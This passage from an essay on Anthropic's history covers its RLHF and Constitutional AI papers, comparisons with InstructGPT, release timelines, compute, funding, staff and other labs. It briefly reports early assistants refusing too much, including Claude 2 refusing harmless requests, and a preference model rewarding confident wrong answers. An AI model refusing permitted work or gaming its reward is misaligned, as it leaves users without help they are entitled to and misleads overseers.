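Anthropic's first full use of RLHF followed in April 2022, with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). People chatted with the company's 52-billion-parameter model about anything they liked. At each turn the model offered two answers, and the person chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, people tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and chose the *more* harmful answer.

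Most of these people found the work through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. At one point about 20 of them were producing 80% of the data. The comparisons came from three kinds of model:

| Model that wrote the answers | Comparisons for helpfulness | Comparisons for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| The model after context distillation | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, offering the best of (usually) 16 attempts as judged by an early preference model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
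| RLHF models, which the team replaced about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

The weekly replacement addressed a weakness that Stiennon's team had seen. A preference model becomes less reliable as answers improve, because its training data contains few very good ones. Bai's team trained the best assistant they could, collected comparisons of its answers, added these to the old ones, and trained a new preference model and a new assistant. Ziegler's team had recommended in 2019 working in batches like this.

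To check that the gain came from better data and not just more of it, the team trained two assistants on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons from the first row of the table, and the other used an equal mix from all three rows. The crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mix.

Anthropic supervised its labellers less closely than OpenAI had. It chose them for the quality of their writing and did not check whether they made the same choices as its researchers. Bai and colleagues later found that the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's 2020 summary project. Open conversation is harder to judge than a summary, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, Anthropic got a good assistant without the close supervision that had taken OpenAI so much effort, so this part of OpenAI's experience may have mattered less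 for conversation than for summaries.

The penalty for drifting from the original model also mattered less. Bai's team set its strength at 0.001 and thought it might be unnecessary. They found that the score rose roughly with the square root of the distance from the original model, so doubling the gain took about four times the distance.

Anthropic's researchers tested whether training on human feedback damaged the model's other abilities. On seven standard tests, including general knowledge and reading, it made small models noticeably worse. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt included no examples, and about as well as before when it did. TriviaQA was an exception. The large models also became slightly better at programming, though the human comparisons contained almost no code.

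The difference may be partly because the comparisons came from the largest model, which wrote differently from the small ones. But a laboratory that could only afford small models would have concluded that RLHF makes a model less capable. Anthropic could find out otherwise because its founders had first built a series of large models, and here their experience with pretraining may have helped more than their experience with RLHF.

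Early versions of the assistant recommended therapy to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure. Bai's team traced this to how they had collected feedback. People had always picked the more harmful answer, so the model could learn from the data what to avoid, but not how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request. It refused too much because refusing was easy and scored well.

The preference model could also easily give a wrong answer a high score. In one test, it scored a confident explanation of American presidential elections that got the number of electors wrong much higher than a response admitting ignorance. RLHF can't teach a model to avoid errors that people can't spot.

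### InstructGPT

OpenAI had published a very similar result five weeks earlier. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with RLHF. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers to requests and ranked the model's own answers. Many of the requests came from customers who had used earlier versions of InstructGPT through OpenAI's website, a source Anthropic didn't have. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

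Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took about 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

Bai and colleagues compared Anthropic's project with OpenAI's. OpenAI first trained its model to imitate the contractors' answers, while Anthropic went straight from context distillation to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's preference models had up to 52 billion parameters, compared with at most 6 billion for OpenAI's. OpenAI mixed ordinary pretraining into the last stage to stop test scores from falling, which Anthropic didn't need to do. Only Anthropic trained separately for harmlessness and updated its models every week.

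The InstructGPT and Anthropic papers share only one author, Amanda Askell, who worked on InstructGPT before she left OpenAI. Five of InstructGPT's 20 authors had written at least one of the three earlier papers, compared with two of the 31 on Anthropic's paper. InstructGPT's first two authors, Ouyang and Wu, had both worked on the 2020 summarization research.

By early 2022, both OpenAI and Anthropic could train models with RLHF. OpenAI had continued the work without Anthropic's founders, and Anthropic had not fallen well behind, so the expertise was not confined to the founders or to the people who ran the earlier projects. OpenAI was probably somewhat ahead, since it had been offering InstructGPT models to customers since January.

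Anthropic's method was largely public. Bai and colleagues write that they followed the approach of the 2020 summary paper, including using the preference model's score directly as the reward. They saw "no good reason" for that choice other than precedent.

Like the successful laser builders in Collins's study, Anthropic's founders could go beyond the papers and ask people who had already made the method work, because those people were former colleagues. Askell and colleagues thank Leike and Wu, who were then at OpenAI, for comments on a draft, and Christiano for discussions. A well-funded stranger might have had to make these contacts first, although researchers at rival laboratories often comment on each other's drafts.

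Google's conversational model LaMDA, which it described in January 2022, was larger than Anthropic's and also learned from human judgements. But Google asked people to rate single answers instead of comparing two, and it did not use reinforcement learning, although it had the skill to do so. The advantage Anthropic's founders had over Google was probably that they already believed in the method.

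### Constitutional AI

Anthropic then went beyond what its founders had done at OpenAI. *Constitutional AI*, which the company published in December 2022, describes a way to train a harmless assistant without asking people to judge which answers are harmful. The method replaces those judgements with a written list of principles, which the company called a constitution.

Training starts from a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless, and it has two stages. In the first, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers:

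1. The model receives a request designed to provoke a harmful answer, such as how to break into a neighbour's wifi, and answers it.
2. It receives one of 16 principles, chosen at random, and has to explain how its answer violates the principle.
3. It rewrites the answer to remove the problem, and may repeat the process with other principles.
4. The researchers train a model to give the rewritten answers straight away.

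In the second stage, a model does the labellers' job. The researchers give it a request, two answers and a principle, and ask in multiple-choice form which answer fits the principle better. If it assigns answer A a probability of 80%, that probability becomes the label. The researchers then train a preference model on these labels and on human comparisons for helpfulness, and continue with ordinary reinforcement learning.

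Anthropic used about 183,000 provocative requests, more than three-quarters of them written by a model. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, at a similar level of helpfulness. It also tended to explain its objections instead of replying evasively, which had been the April assistant's main fault.

In a conversation that Anthropic filmed, one founder says that he and Amodei had discussed the idea of writing a constitution for a model for a while, and that their first versions were quite complicated. They simplified it a great deal after realising that models were already good at multiple-choice exams, so a prompt with the right principle could achieve much of what they wanted. Another founder recalls that changing a model's whole behaviour this way "sounded incredibly crazy at the time".

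Amodei told Midha that in this method the AI gives the feedback in place of human raters. That was only partly true of the 2022 version, in which people still supplied all the comparisons for helpfulness. The preference model and the reinforcement learning also came from RLHF. The idea of having models help judge other models had precedents at OpenAI, where Christiano and Amodei co-wrote a similar proposal in 2018. Anthropic added a written text that outsiders could read and argue with, and a simple procedure that worked on a large language model.

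Amodei said that Anthropic had tried to add as little of its own content as possible to the constitution's principles and had drawn on the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service. By September 2023 the constitution was about five pages long.

Developers now also use large-scale reinforcement learning for tasks such as mathematics and programming, which need no preference model because a computer can check the answers. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. It mostly explains why the model should behave in certain ways instead of listing separate principles, but it keeps firm rules for a few especially dangerous cases.

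## How fast Claude developed, and with how much compute and staff

At the end of 2022 Anthropic could pretrain a large model and turn it into an assistant, but it had not yet released one to the public. It released Claude in March 2023 and roughly matched GPT-4 a year later with Claude 3 Opus. Whether that was fast depends on which dates one compares. How much the founders' experience contributed depends on Anthropic's other resources, which by 2023 included a great deal of money and well over a hundred employees.

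### From founding to Claude 3 Opus

| Model | End of training | Release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | about the start of 2020 | June 2020 |
| Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model | by December 2021 | none |
| GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT | early 2022 | 30 November 2022 |
| First version of Claude | spring or summer 2022 | none |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 |
| Claude 1 | not public | 14 March 2023 |
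| Claude 2 | not public | 11 July 2023 |
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 or later | 4 March 2024 |

OpenAI has given the training dates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The date for GPT-3 is less exact because it is based on Rethink Priorities' estimate that OpenAI held the paper back for about four months. Anthropic wrote in its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, while the press later reported that training finished that summer. For Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic has said only that the training text ran up to August 2023, so training can't have ended before then.

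Anthropic published results from its first large model 11 months after January 2021, finished training the first Claude after about a year and a half, first released a Claude model after 26 months, and released Claude 3 Opus after 38 months.

The lag behind OpenAI depends on the model. Anthropic described its 52-billion-parameter model 18 months after the GPT-3 paper. The two were probably about equally good at predicting text, even though Anthropic used only 40% as much compute. With the constants DeepMind published for its scaling law, the formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for GPT-3 and 2.01 for Anthropic's model, which was smaller but read more text. (The companies used different text, so their real losses would not be comparable.)

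Claude 1 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT. That gap is not a very good measure of how far behind Anthropic was, because both companies had delayed releasing finished models. OpenAI had GPT-3.5 for most of a year before it released ChatGPT, and Anthropic had the first Claude for at least half a year before releasing it. Measured by the end of training, Anthropic was between two and seven months behind.

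The gap to GPT-4 was wider. Claude 3 Opus was released just under 12 months after GPT-4 and trained 12 to 19 months after it. Anthropic was a few months behind OpenAI in the middle of 2022, fell about a year behind when OpenAI finished GPT-4, and then caught up with that model while OpenAI was working on the next one.

### Comparing the scores

Two tests cover most of these models. MMLU is the set of exam questions on which DeepMind compared Chinchilla with Gopher. HumanEval, which OpenAI published in July 2021, has 164 short programming problems. The model writes a Python function for each problem, and each function is run to check that it works. The scores below come from the models' developers, and GPT-3's HumanEval score comes from the OpenAI team that built the test.

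| Model | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 43.9% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0% | 48.1% |
| Claude 1.3 | 77.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude 2 | 78.5% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8% | 84.9% |

The columns mix different test conditions. For MMLU, Anthropic let Claude 1.3 and Claude 2 reason in writing before they answered, which usually helps, while the other models had to answer immediately. Without written reasoning, Claude 2 would probably have trailed GPT-4 by more than the 8 points in the table. Claude 3 Opus scored 88.2% when it could reason first.

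Claude 3 Opus's lead in programming is also doubtful. OpenAI measured GPT-4 at 67% on HumanEval around the model's launch, but Jiawei Liu and colleagues, who built a stricter version of the test in 2023, got 88.4% from GPT-4 on the original problems. Changes to the model or differences in prompting may explain some of the gap. HumanEval had also been on the public web since 2021, so later models may have been trained on solutions to it. When Anthropic published its comparison in March 2024, it noted that engineers had reported higher scores for GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version.

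Chatbot Arena, a website that neither company controlled, has people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. In May 2023 GPT-4 had 1274 points, Claude 1 had 1224 and GPT-3.5 had 1155. These ratings imply that people would prefer GPT-4 to Claude 1 about 57% of the time, and Claude 1 to GPT-3.5 about 60% of the time. In late March 2024 Claude 3 Opus took first place from GPT-4 Turbo by a couple of points, effectively a tie.

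The progress in between is less certain. At the start of 2024, the same votes placed Claude 2 slightly below Claude 1, although Claude 2 had done better on both tests. One likely reason is that Claude 2 refused harmless requests, a fault Anthropic admitted when it introduced Claude 3.

Tom Brown told Y Combinator in 2025 that early Claude had fallen short of expectations, and a founder has little reason to invent such a disappointment. The financial writer Hobart (2026) recalls in *Understanding Anthropic* that a more cautious, less commercial breakaway from OpenAI at first seemed to him like a joke. He writes that Anthropic became hard to ignore with Claude 3 Opus and its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

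Anthropic matched the previous year's best model within about three years of its founding, though its first two products did not.

### Training compute

Anthropic has not published enough about any version of Claude for outsiders to calculate its training compute, although they can for the company's 2021 model. The best outside estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources used to build AI models. It puts Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵, and calls both estimates low-precision. Claude 2 is not on Epoch's list of 33 models that probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, either because it used less or because there is too little evidence to tell.

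By these figures Claude 3 Opus used about 128 times as much compute as Anthropic's 2021 model, 51 times as much as GPT-3, and roughly three-quarters as much as GPT-4.

The last comparison is weaker than it looks. For GPT-4, Epoch AI worked from the hardware and the length of the run. For Claude 3 Opus it had no such details, so it worked backwards from test scores:

1. It took models whose compute is known and fitted an S-shaped curve to each test, relating compute to score.
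2. It read off the compute that would normally give the score Claude 3 Opus achieved.
3. It repeated this for every test available and took the median.

To check the method, the researchers hid the known compute of some models and estimated it from the models' scores. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They put DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, at more than four times its true compute, and the largest Llama 3 model at about two-thirds. An error of a factor of 2.2 in either direction would put Claude 3 Opus between 0.7 and 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

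The estimate is also circular as evidence about the founders, because it assumes that Anthropic got an ordinary return from its compute. If unusually skilled staff had reached GPT-4's scores with half the usual compute, the method would overestimate how much they used. The figure therefore can't show whether Anthropic was more efficient than OpenAI.

Between the 2021 paper and the release of Claude 3 Opus, the compute used to train Anthropic's largest model grew by a factor of about 8 or 9 a year, or 6 to 12 allowing for error. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for AI models has grown by an average factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. Anthropic started with less than half of GPT-3's compute and ended near GPT-4's, so it had to grow faster than the field to catch up.

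### What the compute cost

Training Anthropic's largest model of 2021 on the machines Meta used for OPT-175B would have taken less than two weeks and, at $2,500 an hour, cost about $800,000. Experiments, smaller models and failed attempts would have raised the total, possibly to several times that amount.

Claude 3 Opus would have cost about $100 million to train at those prices. The real figure was probably lower, because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar and large customers get discounts. Dario Amodei has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that it used more than twice as much compute as Claude 3 Opus.

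Total spending was much higher than the cost of any one training run. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a short analysis for Epoch AI. Most of that must have gone on other things, such as experiments and running Claude for customers. The bill for the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $10 billion, or about $433 million every four days.

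*Anthropic S-1*, an analysis that Hetzscholdt (2026) had ChatGPT write from the company's share-sale filing, gives Anthropic's 2023 revenue as $41 million. If that is right, compute cost more than ten times its revenue, and investors covered the difference.

In 2021 the final training run cost less than many start-ups raise in their first round, so a lack of money can't be the main reason few others had trained a comparable model. By 2023 a company needed hundreds of millions of dollars a year just to compete.

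### Money and staff by year

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest known model (FLOP) | 1.25 × 10²³ | not public | not public | about 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| New money from investors | $124 million | $580 million | over $2 billion | more from the same backers |
| Spending on compute and infrastructure | not public | not public | $433 million | not public |
| Staff | 13 or 14 at the start | about 50 by December | 160 in July | about 300 in January |

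Kevin Roose reported the staff figure of 160 in The New York Times in July 2023. The figure of 300 comes from Amodei, who told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 people to 800 in the first seven or eight months of that year. The *Constitutional AI* paper has 51 authors, and the table uses that number for December 2022. That count leaves out anyone who didn't work on research and includes one or two visitors.

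OpenAI was larger throughout, with about 770 employees in November 2023. Anthropic matched GPT-4 with less than half as many people, though many of OpenAI's staff were by then working to serve ChatGPT's users.

Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million in April 2022, together more than Amodei's early estimate of $500 million. The larger sums of 2023 came mainly from Amazon and Google, whose chips Anthropic then used. Amazon invested $1.25 billion that September and promised more. This money came too late to have paid for much of Claude 3 Opus's training if that began in the summer or autumn, but early enough for Anthropic to commit to the training without keeping cash in reserve.

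### Who joined

The author lists of Anthropic's papers give a picture of how quickly the newcomers outnumbered the people who had left OpenAI in the split.

| Paper | Date | Authors | From the OpenAI split |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* | December 2021 | 22 | 11 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* | April 2022 | 31 | 11 |
| *Constitutional AI* | December 2022 | 51 | 10 |

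The share fell from a half to a fifth in one year. By the time Anthropic trained Claude 2, most of the people doing the work had never been part of the GPT-3 team. The share doesn't measure who made the decisions, though, and the names at the end of the *Constitutional AI* author list, where senior researchers usually go, are still mostly founders.

Some of them knew how to make software run fast, which helped make up for the absence of the cluster and kernel engineers who had stayed at OpenAI. Nelson Elhage had spent years at the payments company Stripe. Tristan Hume came from the trading firm Jane Street, where he had built a tool that records what a program is doing moment to moment. Neither had a background in language models, but finding out why a chip was idle didn't require one.

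Some researchers also came to Anthropic from Google. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who joined in 2022, had led a Google project that used reinforcement learning to lay out the components of a chip. Mirhoseini had also worked on having a program decide how to divide a neural network among processors, which is close to the problem that took OpenAI's engineers so much effort with GPT-3. She and Goldie both co-wrote *Constitutional AI*. Catherine Olsson had also worked at Google, after her time at OpenAI.

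Others had backgrounds further from AI engineering. Yuntao Bai, who ran many of the first experiments with human feedback, had been a theoretical physicist. Deep Ganguli had directed research at a Stanford institute and co-written the account of the October 2020 workshop on GPT-3. Saurav Kadavath, as a student at Berkeley, had helped build MATH, a widely used set of competition math problems.

Andy Jones is the most interesting example of what a reader of the papers could do. In April 2021, working alone, he published scaling laws for programs that play the board game Hex. He trained many small players, fitted curves to their results, and showed that results on small boards predicted performance on larger ones. He had learned the method well enough from public work to extend it, and Anthropic later hired him. Part of the skill could evidently be learned from papers, but one gifted outsider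 doesn't prove that it was easy to pick up, and he was working with small models, where a mistake wastes hours rather than weeks.

The best-known people to join Anthropic from OpenAI did so after the release of Claude 3 Opus, too late to have contributed to it. Jan Leike, who had run OpenAI's long-term safety research, joined in May 2024. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led the work that turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT, joined in August 2024 and stayed about six months.

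### Why the inputs are hard to separate

Anthropic's experience, money and staff were linked, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Its first investors put in $124 million in May 2021, when the company was five months old, had no product and was seven months away from publishing its first paper. They had little to judge except a plan and the people proposing it, whose most impressive work was GPT-3.

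A simple product makes the difficulty visible:

useful compute = money × computation per dollar × share that ends up in a sound model

Experienced founders can persuade investors to provide more money for compute, and they can waste less of it on unproductive training runs. Suppose one company raises $500 million for compute and wastes a fifth of it, while another raises $800 million and wastes half. Both get $400 million worth of useful training, and at the same prices their models would probably score about the same, so no one could tell from the scores alone which company had the better engineers.

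Comparing only companies with equal budgets doesn't help either. It isolates the engineering skill that a well-funded reader of the papers would have lacked, but it leaves out the money that the founders' record attracted, so it understates what Anthropic gained from its founders. Comparing Anthropic with an average start-up overstates the effect of the founders' skill, because it credits that skill with everything the money bought.

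Anthropic's fundraising is also poor evidence that its founders' skill was real. A founder's famous paper impresses investors whether or not the founder could train a similar model without former colleagues. Many early backers also cared about AI safety, and the founders' reasons for leaving OpenAI may have mattered to them as much as technical ability. Anthropic was also lucky to raise money when it did. About $500 million of its April 2022 round came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed seven months later. If Anthropic had sought that money at the end of the year, it might have trained a much smaller Claude.

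Hobart sees the company's early history as one bet on scaling laws. In that reading, the founders' contribution was choosing what to spend the money on. A company with the same funds but less conviction might have spread them over several lines of research.

Anthropic's hiring also depended partly on its founders. Sandipan Kundu, a co-author of *Constitutional AI*, had written physics papers with the co-founder Jared Kaplan at Johns Hopkins University before either worked at Anthropic. A company without Kaplan would have been unlikely to find Kundu, and might not have thought of looking for a theoretical physicist. People also joined Anthropic because it had large models to work on, which investors had paid for. Later recruits brought skills that the founders lacked, but their contribution was still partly a result of the founders' influence.

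Anthropic still tells investors that it depends on its founders. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported for Fortune that the risk factors in the company's 2026 filing include Amodei's reputation. Under the terms Anthropic set out for the sale, the founders' votes come from a single special share with no claim on profits, and a separate trust will elect most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that the trust will take over only once enough of them have left.

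This warning is evidence about who had authority in 2026, not about who knew how to keep a training run stable in 2021. Lawyers put such warnings into filings to protect the company from lawsuits, and companies with well-known chief executives often include one. Over the past five years, Anthropic has also come to depend on its own models. Nolan quotes the company's warning that they write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research.

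### Whether the split sped up a race

In late 2022 OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman immediately told employees to rush out a competing product, four people familiar with the matter told Reuters for *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later.

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel had already given a similar account in The Atlantic in November 2023, based on interviews with current and former OpenAI employees. The agreement between the two reports makes the story more credible, but some of the same people may have talked to both, and the sources were remembering a decision that had since become famous.

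A company can decide on a release and put a chat window in front of an existing model in two weeks, but training a model takes far longer. OpenAI already had GPT-3.5 and had been working on a conversational version, so its ability to build ChatGPT didn't come from Anthropic. If the account is right, Anthropic changed the date of ChatGPT's release and perhaps the choice of model, since OpenAI could have waited for GPT-4.

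The episode also makes the three-and-a-half-month lag between ChatGPT and Claude an unreliable measure of Anthropic's progress. If OpenAI had not heard the rumour and had waited until GPT-4 was ready, the two companies might have released their first chatbots on the same day.

Critics of Anthropic, some of whom worry about AI safety themselves, see this as part of a longer pattern. They argue that Amodei and his colleagues did more than almost anyone to start the race they later warned about. At OpenAI, the group scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 and published the results and the scaling laws, so competitors could see what to do next. It then founded a second company with the same expertise, and each company gave the other a reason to hurry.

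Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) supports part of this. She reports that Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 of the chips that Microsoft was about to deliver for GPT-3, while other OpenAI researchers argued for growing more gradually. She also argues that no other company or investor put very large sums into scaling until ChatGPT had shown there was public demand. If she is right, the founders can't excuse themselves by saying that someone else would soon have done the same.

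However, others were already training bigger models than GPT-3. DeepMind had Gopher by the end of 2021, and Google's PaLM, which it described in April 2022, used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. ChatGPT mainly changed how much money went into such models and how willing companies were to release them to the public. The ideas were also spreading to existing companies. Hao writes that Geoffrey Irving brought a memo in favour of scaling language models when he moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019.

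In its main reply, *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic argued that some of the most serious problems may appear only in very capable systems, and that methods such as Constitutional AI work only on large models. A safety laboratory far behind the leaders would then be studying the wrong systems. Anthropic conceded that this creates a difficult trade-off, because the same research could speed up dangerous technology. As an example of restraint, it cited its decision to use the first Claude for safety research instead of releasing it.

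Anthropic's own experiments give the argument some support, since training on human feedback harmed other abilities mainly in small models. But Anthropic learned this from a 52-billion-parameter model in 2022, when Google had a model ten times that size. The finding is a reason to have large models, but it isn't obviously a reason to have the best one or to sell it.

If Reuters' sources are right, withholding Claude from sale did not stop OpenAI from reacting to it. A company can alarm its rivals with a model it has not released, especially when those rivals used to work with the people who built it.

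The effect of the split itself is harder to separate from that of the founders' earlier work at OpenAI. If they had stayed, one company would have had this experience instead of two, and perhaps a stronger voice for caution inside it. OpenAI might also have moved faster with Amodei's group, but losing them can't have slowed it down very much, since it finished GPT-4 twenty months after they resigned.

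People still disagree about what Anthropic should do now that it is one of the leaders. Mowshowitz interprets the 2026 filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. He says that the business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if this fails.

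## What other laboratories show about experience and compute

Other companies differed from Anthropic in their experience, money and staff, so comparing them gives a rough test of how much each matters. OpenAI lost part of the GPT-3 team but kept its supply of compute. Some of the companies that started in 2022 and 2023 had founders who had helped invent the methods, and one grew out of a hedge fund.

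### OpenAI after the split

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, twenty months after the December meeting, without the people who had gone to Anthropic. The company wrote in *GPT-4*, its March 2023 announcement, that it had rebuilt all its training software over the previous two years and designed a supercomputer with Microsoft. It trained GPT-3.5 as a "test run" of the new system and fixed the bugs it found. OpenAI described the GPT-4 run as "unprecedentedly stable" by its own standards.

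Two years before March 2023 was only a few months after the split, so some of the experience of the people who left was with a system that OpenAI was about to replace.

Sam Altman has credited Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor with leading GPT-4's pretraining. Neither is listed among the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors. Altman writes in *Jakub and Szymon* that they had scaled up the system that played Dota 2 and built much of OpenAI's infrastructure. Their experience with large training runs apparently carried over from a video game to text. That experience can't have been enough by itself, though, because Susan Zhang had also worked on the Dota system and still struggled with OPT-175B at Meta.

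The written knowledge stayed behind as well. To predict GPT-4's loss, OpenAI fitted this formula to small models, as OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the training compute, a and b are fitted constants (b is negative), and c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. OpenAI took the formula from a 2020 paper by Tom Henighan and 18 colleagues, and six of those 19 people were at Anthropic by 2021. Without those six, OpenAI predicted the final loss shortly after the run began, using no partial results, and came very close to the actual figure.

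OpenAI also tried to predict how many HumanEval programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Their predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

OpenAI could evidently do without the people who left. But it still employed others who knew each part of the work, and it had Microsoft's money, so its success doesn't mean that a company could do without people with that knowledge altogether.

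### Five new companies

For this comparison, a model reaches GPT-4's level if it scores within three percentage points of the 86.4% that GPT-4 got on MMLU at its launch. The scores come from the developers, who did not all test in the same way. Epoch AI estimated most of the compute figures, and the one for DeepSeek comes from numbers the company published.

| Company | Founded | Founders' earlier work on leading models | Compute for the matching model (FLOP) | Months from founding | Months after GPT-4's release |
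|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI after the split | 2015 (split December 2020) | GPT-3 and Dota 2, among staff who stayed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 27 from the split | 0 |
| Inflection | March 2022 | Chinchilla and other DeepMind models | 1.0 × 10²⁵ (Inflection-2.5) | 24 | 12 |
| Adept | early 2022 | The Transformer; large models at OpenAI and Google | not public | not reached | not reached |
| xAI | March 2023 | Models at DeepMind, Google and OpenAI | 3.0 × 10²⁵ (Grok-2) | 17 | 17 |
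| Mistral | April 2023 | Chinchilla; Meta's first Llama | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (Mistral Large 2) | 15 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | None | 3.3 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek-V3) | 17 | 21 |

Anthropic took 38 months from its founding to match GPT-4, longer than any other new company that did so. This is an unfair test of the value of GPT-3 experience, because a company founded in 2023 could read or rent a great deal that Anthropic had to work out in 2021. Anthropic and Inflection were the quickest when measured from GPT-4's release, taking 12 months each. If a score of 81% counted as a match, Mistral would have needed ten months from its founding and xAI twelve.

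**Inflection** is the closest parallel to Anthropic. Two of its three founders had worked at DeepMind, which Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded and where Karén Simonyan had co-written the Chinchilla paper. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. It reported that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 would put that at 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Epoch AI assumes the model used at least 10²⁵, the reported figure for the weaker Inflection-2. Inflection-2.5 came out three days after Claude 3 Opus. Given enough money, experience from DeepMind apparently served as well as experience from the GPT-3 team. But Inflection had very little business despite its good model, and twelve days after the release Microsoft hired Suleyman and Simonyan, and then most of the staff.

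**Adept** had at least as impressive a group. David Luan had been OpenAI's vice president of engineering, and Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar had helped invent the Transformer, the design that nearly all large language models use. Erich Elsen, another Chinchilla author, was one of its first researchers. Adept raised about $415 million within roughly a year, not far from the $500 million Dario Amodei had wanted for Anthropic. It spent the money on software that operates other software for the user. One of the models it released, Persimmon-8B, took about this much compute:

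6 × 8 billion parameters × 737 billion tokens ≈ 3.5 × 10²² FLOP

That is about a six-hundredth of GPT-4's total. Vaswani and Parmar left Adept before the end of 2022, and in June 2024 Amazon hired Luan and much of his team. Experienced founders don't guarantee a leading model, even with money, but Adept is a weak test of whether its founders could have built one, because the company had a different goal.

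**Mistral** has a reputation for building capable models with few resources. Its founders, Arthur Mensch from DeepMind and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix from Meta, raised €105 million within weeks, and their first model had only 7 billion parameters. But Mistral Large 2, the model that matched GPT-4, probably used about as much compute as GPT-4 did. According to the notes in *Compute-intensive models*, a database of AI models, this estimate is based partly on Mistral Large 2's own MMLU score, so it can't show whether Mistral was unusually efficient.

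Meta is a better comparison. Lample and Lacroix, two of the people behind Llama, had left for Mistral, yet Meta released a model of GPT-4's class one day before Mistral did. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its model. As with OpenAI and Anthropic, both the parent company and the spin-out produced models of this class.

**xAI** had both advantages. Elon Musk recruited eleven co-founders, most of them from leading laboratories, and one of them, Igor Babuschkin, is on GPT-4's author list. Grok-2 used about 1.4 times GPT-4's compute and arrived three weeks after Mistral Large 2, so Musk's money didn't get xAI to that level any faster. The money mattered more for Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025 after using 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and about 22 times GPT-4's compute. Few start-ups could have paid for that. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Grok-3 as probably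 inefficient for its size.

**DeepSeek** is the hardest case for anyone who thinks a company needs people from the leading laboratories. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran a Chinese hedge fund. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied the roughly 200 researchers behind DeepSeek's main papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which keeps the compute down:

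6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with about 16% of GPT-4's compute. None of the British laser builders Collins interviewed had succeeded from written sources alone, but DeepSeek seems to have come fairly close to doing so. Its staff had experience, but they had gained most of it through their own work. The hedge fund that finances DeepSeek had run large GPU clusters for years, and DeepSeek trained several smaller language models before V3.

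Google's case is a reason to be cautious about explaining a laboratory's progress by its experience and compute. Its researchers had invented the Transformer, and it had more chips than any other laboratory on the list. It still announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its answer to GPT-4, nine months after GPT-4's release, and the model took more than twice as much compute to train. The delay is more likely due to slow decisions and divided teams, which a table of founders and FLOP would not show.

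### What late entrants could copy

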